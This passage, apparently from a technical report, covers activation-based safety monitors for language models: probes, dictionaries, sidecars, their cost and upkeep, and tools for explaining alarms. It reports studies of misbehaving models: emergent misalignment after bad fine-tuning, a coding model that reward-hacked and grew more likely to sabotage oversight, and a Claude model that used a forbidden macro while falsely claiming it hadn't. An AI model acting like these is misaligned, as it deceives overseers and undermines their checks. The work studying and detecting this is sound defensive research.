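Building the probe into the serving software can reduce this overhead. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, a probe built in this way increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%, with up to 32 requests running at once. Reading the prompt as well delayed the first token by about 1% to 2%. The probe reads three layers, which raised its AUROC for hallucination to 0.796, from 0.775 with one layer. Eight layers reached only 0.799 and needed more memory and time. But Anthropic's jailbreak probe kept improving up to all layers, so developers have to test on their own task to find the best number.

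Serving software also makes it easy to read the wrong activations. It processes many users' tokens together in one large array whose rows change at every step, so a monitor has to work out which rows belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that in vLLM, a widely used serving program, Llama layers postpone adding the MLP's output to the residual stream. Code that takes the first value a layer returns therefore gets the MLP output instead of the residual stream, and a residual probe would receive values quite unlike those it was trained on. Khatri's software corrects for this, but it doesn't provide access to the MLP's hidden layer, so a neuron monitor would need custom code.

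A builder must also decide whether generation waits for the monitor. If it waits, the monitor can stop an answer before the next token, or soon after if the software batches requests. If it doesn't wait, a slow monitor falls behind. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. Waiting for the probe halved the generation speed, and not waiting meant discarding about half of the activations. These tests used GPT-2 on a laptop processor, so they illustrate the choice but are a poor guide to the overhead on a modern GPU.

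### Where the million-fold savings come from

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. After training on synthetic conversations, the best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six other datasets. This was comparable to text classifiers and prompted models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the probes needed about a million times fewer operations.

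The million comes from dividing the 16 billion operations per token of an 8-billion-parameter text monitor by the probe's 16,384. This figure applies only if the 70-billion-parameter model is already running to answer the user, so that getting its activations needs no extra computation. If an operator ran that model only to feed the probe, reaching layer 31 of 80 would take about 54 billion operations per token, over three times as many as the text monitor. The best probe was also less accurate than the best language model at a 1% false positive rate, catching 43% of high-stakes cases compared with 55%.

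Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found a similar ratio with probes on Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, needed about 760,000 times as many additional operations as their rolling-average probe. It was somewhat more accurate on complete answers, with an AUROC of 0.996 against the probe's 0.971.

Anthropic's 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared a wider range of options. The percentages below give each option's computation as a share of the guarded model's. Those marked "illustrative" are stand-ins for the real values, which depend on confidential details of the model.

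| Monitor | Added computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Probe after a question added to the prompt | 3% |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Separate text classifiers, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |

The retrained layer performed about as well as the largest separate classifier and used roughly a sixth of the compute. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on this. By these figures, the added question made a probe use about 30 times as much compute, but the probe was no more accurate than a linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average. Using either that linear probe or the retrained layer as the first stage in front of a full-sized classifier cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The linear probe was the better first stage when total compute was limited to less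 than 5% of what the full-sized classifier used. None of these tests included attackers who adapted to the monitor.

All these savings come from reusing computation, and the choice of representation changes them comparatively little. On Llama 3.1 8B, a monitor with 1,000 latents would still need about 2,000 times fewer operations than a text monitor the size of Llama.

A monitor's accuracy can affect total compute more than its own arithmetic does. Suppose a cascade's second stage is a text model that takes 16 billion operations per token. Each percentage point of traffic that the first stage escalates then adds an average of 160 million operations per token. Replacing a residual probe with 1,000 latents would save compute overall if it reduced escalation by more than 0.05 percentage points at the same detection rate. A full encoder would have to reduce it by more than 1.7 points. Anthropic's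 production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so a small improvement in accuracy could save more compute than a few hundred latents add.

### The cost of a sidecar

A sidecar is a second model that reads the same text only so that a monitor can use its activations. Operators need one when they can't access the main model's activations, for example because another company hosts it. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a sidecar, requires 16 billion operations per token and 16 GB of memory. This increases computation by about 11% when the main model has 70 billion parameters and by 100% when it has 8 billion.

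Goodfire's monitor for Rakuten works this way. Goodfire calculated that it was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 at finding personal data, with comparable accuracy. The saving comes from running a small model instead of a large one, and Goodfire notes that it applies equally to probes on raw activations. The small model, Llama, needed a probe to do this well, since its F1 score was only 51% when Goodfire simply asked it to find the data, compared with 96% for the latent probe. The much smaller DeBERTa model did at least as well as the latent probe and would probably have cost less to run.

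Goodfire's monitor reads layer 12, so an operator could skip the later layers and reduce the sidecar's computation to about 6 billion operations per token. Splitting messages into overlapping pieces may offset some of that reduction. In Goodfire's tests, each 128-token piece shared 32 tokens with the next, which adds about a third more tokens to process in a long message.

A sidecar larger than the text monitor it replaces makes little sense if the only aim is to save computation. In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B as a sidecar, running smaller models' answers through it to get scores from its probe. A full pass through Qwen2.5 32B takes about eight times as much computation as the text monitor Qwen3Guard.

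Separate models also take up memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared classifiers that read a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's activations with separate safety models that screened prompts before they reached it. The setups with classifiers used 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory, and those with separate safety models used 8.0 to 22.8 GB.

### Training a probe and training a dictionary

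Training a probe takes thousands of labelled texts, or tens of thousands for a demanding task. Tillman and Mossing had 2,610 expert-labelled passages for moderation and about 10,000 examples for each of their other tasks, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Training needs only modest computing power. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes from stored activations in up to two hours on one GPU, though their datasets and activations took up 414 GB. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B as a text classifier also took them about two hours, on a faster GPU, so a probe's main advantage is that it takes less computing to run.

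A neuron monitor also requires a search for which neurons to read. Storing one pooled value per text for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons takes about 9 GB for 10,000 texts at 16 bits per value. Storing every token's values would take 4.6 TB if the texts averaged 500 tokens, so it's better to pool while the model runs.

Dictionaries need no labels, but they learn from far more text:

| Dictionary | Training text | Reported computing |
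|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 500 million tokens | One GPU, time not given |
| Dictionaries for a benchmark audit | 1.5 billion tokens each | About 12 hours each on one H100 |
| Gemma Scope | 4 to 16 billion tokens each | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, for the whole collection |
| GPT-4o, 512,000 latents | 136 billion tokens, plus 7.7 billion for fine-tuning | Not given |

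The first row comes from *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the second from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the third from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), and the last from Tillman and Mossing. If 10,000 labelled texts average 500 tokens, they contain 5 million tokens. OpenAI's dictionary used nearly 29,000 times as many.

The total for Gemma Scope covers more than 2,000 dictionaries, so it is a poor guide to how much compute one dictionary needs. A small team could train a dictionary at the scale of the first two rows, but finding good settings can take much more compute than the final run. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about 3 hours on one H200 GPU for a typical single-layer transcoder, but about 300 hours for all their runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

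Much of the computation in training a dictionary goes into producing the activations it is trained on. For a dictionary with 32,768 latents, the training itself takes about 1.6 billion operations per token (six for each of its 268 million weights), while running Llama as far as its middle layer takes 8 billion. Lieberum and colleagues therefore saved their activations to disk, which they estimated was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. The activations for eight billion tokens at one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB.

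### Sharing a dictionary between monitors

Since a dictionary isn't tied to one task, several monitors can share its training cost. Let D be the cost of training it and s the average amount it saves on each monitor, for example through fewer labels or less time spent finding misleading cues. With n monitors, the dictionary pays for itself if

n·s > D

The extra running cost should also be subtracted from s, which can be negative if latents are less accurate. A dictionary that takes 12 GPU-hours to train might repay its cost with one or two monitors. One on the scale of OpenAI's would need many monitors to repay its cost, unless the company had already trained it for research. For a builder who downloads a public dictionary, D is close to zero.

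Sharing a dictionary helps less with the compute needed to run the monitors. Twenty monitors that each read 1,000 different latents need 20,000 latents, or 164 million operations per token on Llama. Twenty residual probes that each read one layer need 164,000. Residual probes also share everything the model has computed, so adding another monitor takes little extra compute with them too, as it does with a dictionary.

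Tillman and Mossing recommend latents when computation is limited at run time but available for training, and a plain probe when it is limited at both stages. Their plain probe usually read only the last token, so a builder should first try one that can use the whole text, which adds almost no computation.

### Upkeep

A builder has to repeat some of this work after each model update. By Gao's formula, resetting a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate takes about 3,000 harmless texts, or 1.5 million tokens at 500 tokens each. Refitting a probe on 10,000 labelled texts takes 5 million tokens. Either is a short job on one GPU. Training a new dictionary of the size in the benchmark audit would take 1.5 billion tokens, but a builder can sometimes adapt the old one. In one case, 5 million more tokens were enough to repair a Mistral dictionary after chat training.

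Paying people to label examples may cost more than any of this. Labels on users' prompts stay valid when the model changes, so a prompt monitor can reuse its old examples. A monitor that reads answers may need newly labelled examples, because the new model writes differently.

A sidecar avoids most of this work because it can stay the same when the main model changes. The operator still has to test it on the new model's answers. But it receives only the text, so it can't detect a lie that depends on information held only in the main model.

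## Explaining an alarm and finding behaviour nobody labelled

When a residual probe raises an alarm, the reviewer sees a score but no reason for it. A dictionary monitor can list the latents behind the score, each with a description. Developers also use latents to find misleading cues in training data and to look for behaviour nobody has thought to label. These uses could justify a dictionary even where a plain probe is more accurate, but other methods can do some of the same work with fewer resources.

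### What a reviewer learns from the latents

If a monitor computes its score by adding up a few chosen latents, we can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. In the NExT-Guard example, the two latents contributed 4.2 and 1.0 to a score of 5.2, so the first accounted for about four-fifths of it.

The meaning of each latent is much less certain. A latent described as "instructions for making weapons" may respond to chemistry in general, and the reviewer can't always tell by checking which tokens activated it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that many of the latents they studied respond to a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, and that the tokens that activated these latents had no obvious connection with that property.

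A dictionary can also help to explain an alarm from a residual probe. Write e = r − r̂ for the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The probe's score is then

w·r = w·b_dec + Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) + w·e

Each latent contributes f_i (w·d_i), and no latent accounts for w·e. Suppose the score is 4.0 and the alarm threshold is 3. The constant contributes 0.3, a latent for explosives 1.5, a latent for step-by-step instructions 0.8 and all other latents together 0.1. The remaining 1.3 is w·e, so about a third of the score has no explanation, and the explained 2.7 alone would not have raised the alarm. Dictionaries often reconstruct unfamiliar text less well, so the unexplained part may be largest for unfamiliar requests, where a reviewer most needs help.

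Even a complete breakdown explains only the monitor's score. It doesn't establish that the request was harmful or explain why the model answered as it did. A reviewer hardly needs the latents when the conversation is openly harmful, but they are more useful when the text looks innocent and the reviewer has to decide whether the alarm was a mistake.

### Question marks in the training data

There is better evidence that a learned dictionary can help find faults in a dataset. Smith and colleagues ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the harmful requests in HarmBench and the harmless ones in Alpaca, then looked at what the top latents responded to. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, while Alpaca included questions. A probe could have learned to treat questions as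 harmless, and would then have missed harmful requests phrased as questions.

Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. Since the fault lay in the data rather than the model, they suggest that a developer could check a dataset using a small model with a public dictionary, then train the monitor on a larger model without one.

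Kantamneni and colleagues found a way to see what a probe has learned without using a dictionary. They trained an ordinary linear probe, ran it over a large collection of pretraining text and read the passages with the highest scores. If a probe has learned to look for question marks, those passages will be full of questions on many subjects. One of their datasets contained texts by people and by AI. Using dictionary latents, they found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. They found the same faults in the dataset by analysing ordinary probes.

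Kantamneni and Engels still say in their post that latents made the work considerably easier, partly because the public website Neuronpedia already shows which texts activate each latent. They also expect their own method to miss a cue that is only second or third in importance. Suppose a probe's score is 3a + b, where a measures harmful content and b measures a spurious cue. Nearly all the highest-scoring passages will be harmful, and a reader could easily overlook the cue they also share. A ranked list of latents shows the harmful content and the cue separately.

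A classifier that counts words and punctuation would probably have worked too for cues this simple, with almost no computation. Latents should have a bigger advantage with cues without fixed wording, such as a difference in tone, but question marks and full stops don't test that.

### Persona latents

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used latents to investigate a change in behaviour that the training data didn't describe. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of wrong advice on a single subject. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

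To find out what had changed, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 latents from this ranking, adding the latent's direction to the activation at every token. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

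The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Several of the others concern sarcasm. The toxic persona latent ranked only tenth by rise in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so that ranking alone would not have picked them out. The researchers also had to test how each latent affected the model's answers.

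Wang and colleagues found that the rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the rest, even when measured on a single prompt. The test wasn't fully independent, because the nine models used to rank the latents were among those it separated, although they report that one misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant latents. The test also classified whole models by comparing them with an earlier version, which is easier than deciding whether one conversation should raise an alarm.

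The latent did give a kind of early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% (300 examples), when the misalignment score was still zero. "Early" means at a lower share of bad data, since these were separate models rather than one model getting gradually worse. The 5% models may not have been misaligned at all, in which case an operator would call the warning a false alarm.

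The warning is more credible because of a result from a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. This model also scored zero on the misalignment test, and the latent was more active in it. A broader set of behavioural tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The latent's higher activity therefore reflected a problem that the 44 prompts missed, although the broader tests found it as well.

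It is less clear whether the method can find a behaviour that nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues repeated the first ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But their steering test needs a measure of the bad behaviour. They also describe their case as relatively simple, because they already knew about the behaviour, could easily provoke it and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. Months of ordinary training would change many latents for harmless reasons.

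The persona explanation could also have come from reading a model's reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy persona" before answering. The dictionary was more useful for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning. The researchers say they made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they didn't run a controlled comparison.

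### Neurons with descriptions

Neurons can have automatic descriptions too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models without labelled examples. They based the selection on the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the concepts their outputs contributed. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. These neurons could therefore be a useful first alarm for a new kind of harm until the developer has enough labelled examples to train a probe.

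The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including cases of emergent misalignment. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. This avoids a weakness of OpenAI's method, which needs one dictionary to fit the model both before and after training. An auditor can also see directly which neurons' weights have changed.

Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. His evidence includes InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The result is striking for image models, but it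 is little evidence about whether a moderator could understand the neurons behind a particular alarm about text.

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons were harder than latents to match to texts except when strongly active. Neurons therefore seem good enough for generating hypotheses about a model, but a description of a weakly active neuron could easily mislead a reviewer. Using neurons avoids the work of training a dictionary, but they still need descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, compared with 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary.

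### Translating activations into text

Latents and neurons both limit a reviewer to a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Their tool has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a residual-stream vector h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and estimates the original vector. Training minimises the average of

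‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. An SAE has the same goal, but it passes a list of active latents between its two halves instead of text.

Both copies first learn from summaries of the text before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer two-thirds of the way through the Claude models they studied. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in that layer's activations, up from 30% to 40% before reinforcement learning.

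*LatentQA* describes a supervised alternative, which trains a decoder model on example questions and answers so that it can answer open-ended questions about activations. An auditor can then ask about a specific concern, but the training examples need known answers. Nobody has reliable answers for many of the things an auditor wants to know, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested.

Reconstruction doesn't need such answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The verbaliser's descriptions often include made-up details, such as a named source that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model is "thinking" may have a different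 error rate.

The tool's best successes therefore came with independent checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is the same kind of discovery as the question marks, but it started from strange behaviour rather than a labelled dataset.

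In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. SAE latents for numbers ending in 91 supported this, because they were active while the model was still reading the question. The dictionary was useful here for checking a hypothesis that came from another tool.

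A third case has no comparable check. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had not mentioned. The false line is good evidence of a problem, but it can't confirm that the model was trying to mislead a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

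*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards nearer-term safety work. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.

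A text tool would have to be very reliable to serve as such a monitor. To detect whether a model had recognised an evaluation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. At an error rate of 0.1% per description, this method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations if the errors were independent. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. That is encouraging, but 50 conversations are far too few to show that the false alarm rate is 0.1% or less, as a large service needs.

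### One representation or two

An operator can use latents for both the alarm and the explanation, or use a residual probe for the alarm and another tool to investigate it. Using latents for both shows the reviewer exactly what triggered the alarm, whereas a dictionary may explain only part of a residual probe's score. But separating the two lets the operator choose the alarm for its accuracy alone, and if the dictionary goes out of date after a model update, only the explanations get worse.

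Separation also makes expensive tools affordable. Suppose conversations average 1,000 tokens, the alarm flags 0.05% of them, and the text tool writes 200 tokens about each of 50 activations. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the extra computation, as a share of what the model itself uses, would be roughly:

| Investigation tool | On every conversation | On flagged conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 131,072 latents | 6.7% | 0.003% |
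| Text translation | 1,000% | 0.5% |

A latent has a fixed description, so a developer can measure once how often that description is right. The text tool can express far more, but it can make a new mistake at every token. A reviewer investigating an alarm could reasonably start with the text tool's descriptions, then test them by looking at latents or changing the prompt.

A residual probe is unlikely to flag behaviour that its training labels don't cover, so the operator also has to examine some unflagged conversations to find it. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it, and the sample must be about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Comparing a model before and after training, as Wang and colleagues did, can be more efficient, because a change in average activation may be visible before the behaviour is common.

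Once an investigation has found a new behaviour, the developer can label examples of it and train an ordinary probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this kind of cheating in real time. The labels should come from evidence such as training records or the model's actions, because a probe trained on the text tool's descriptions would also learn the tool's mistakes.
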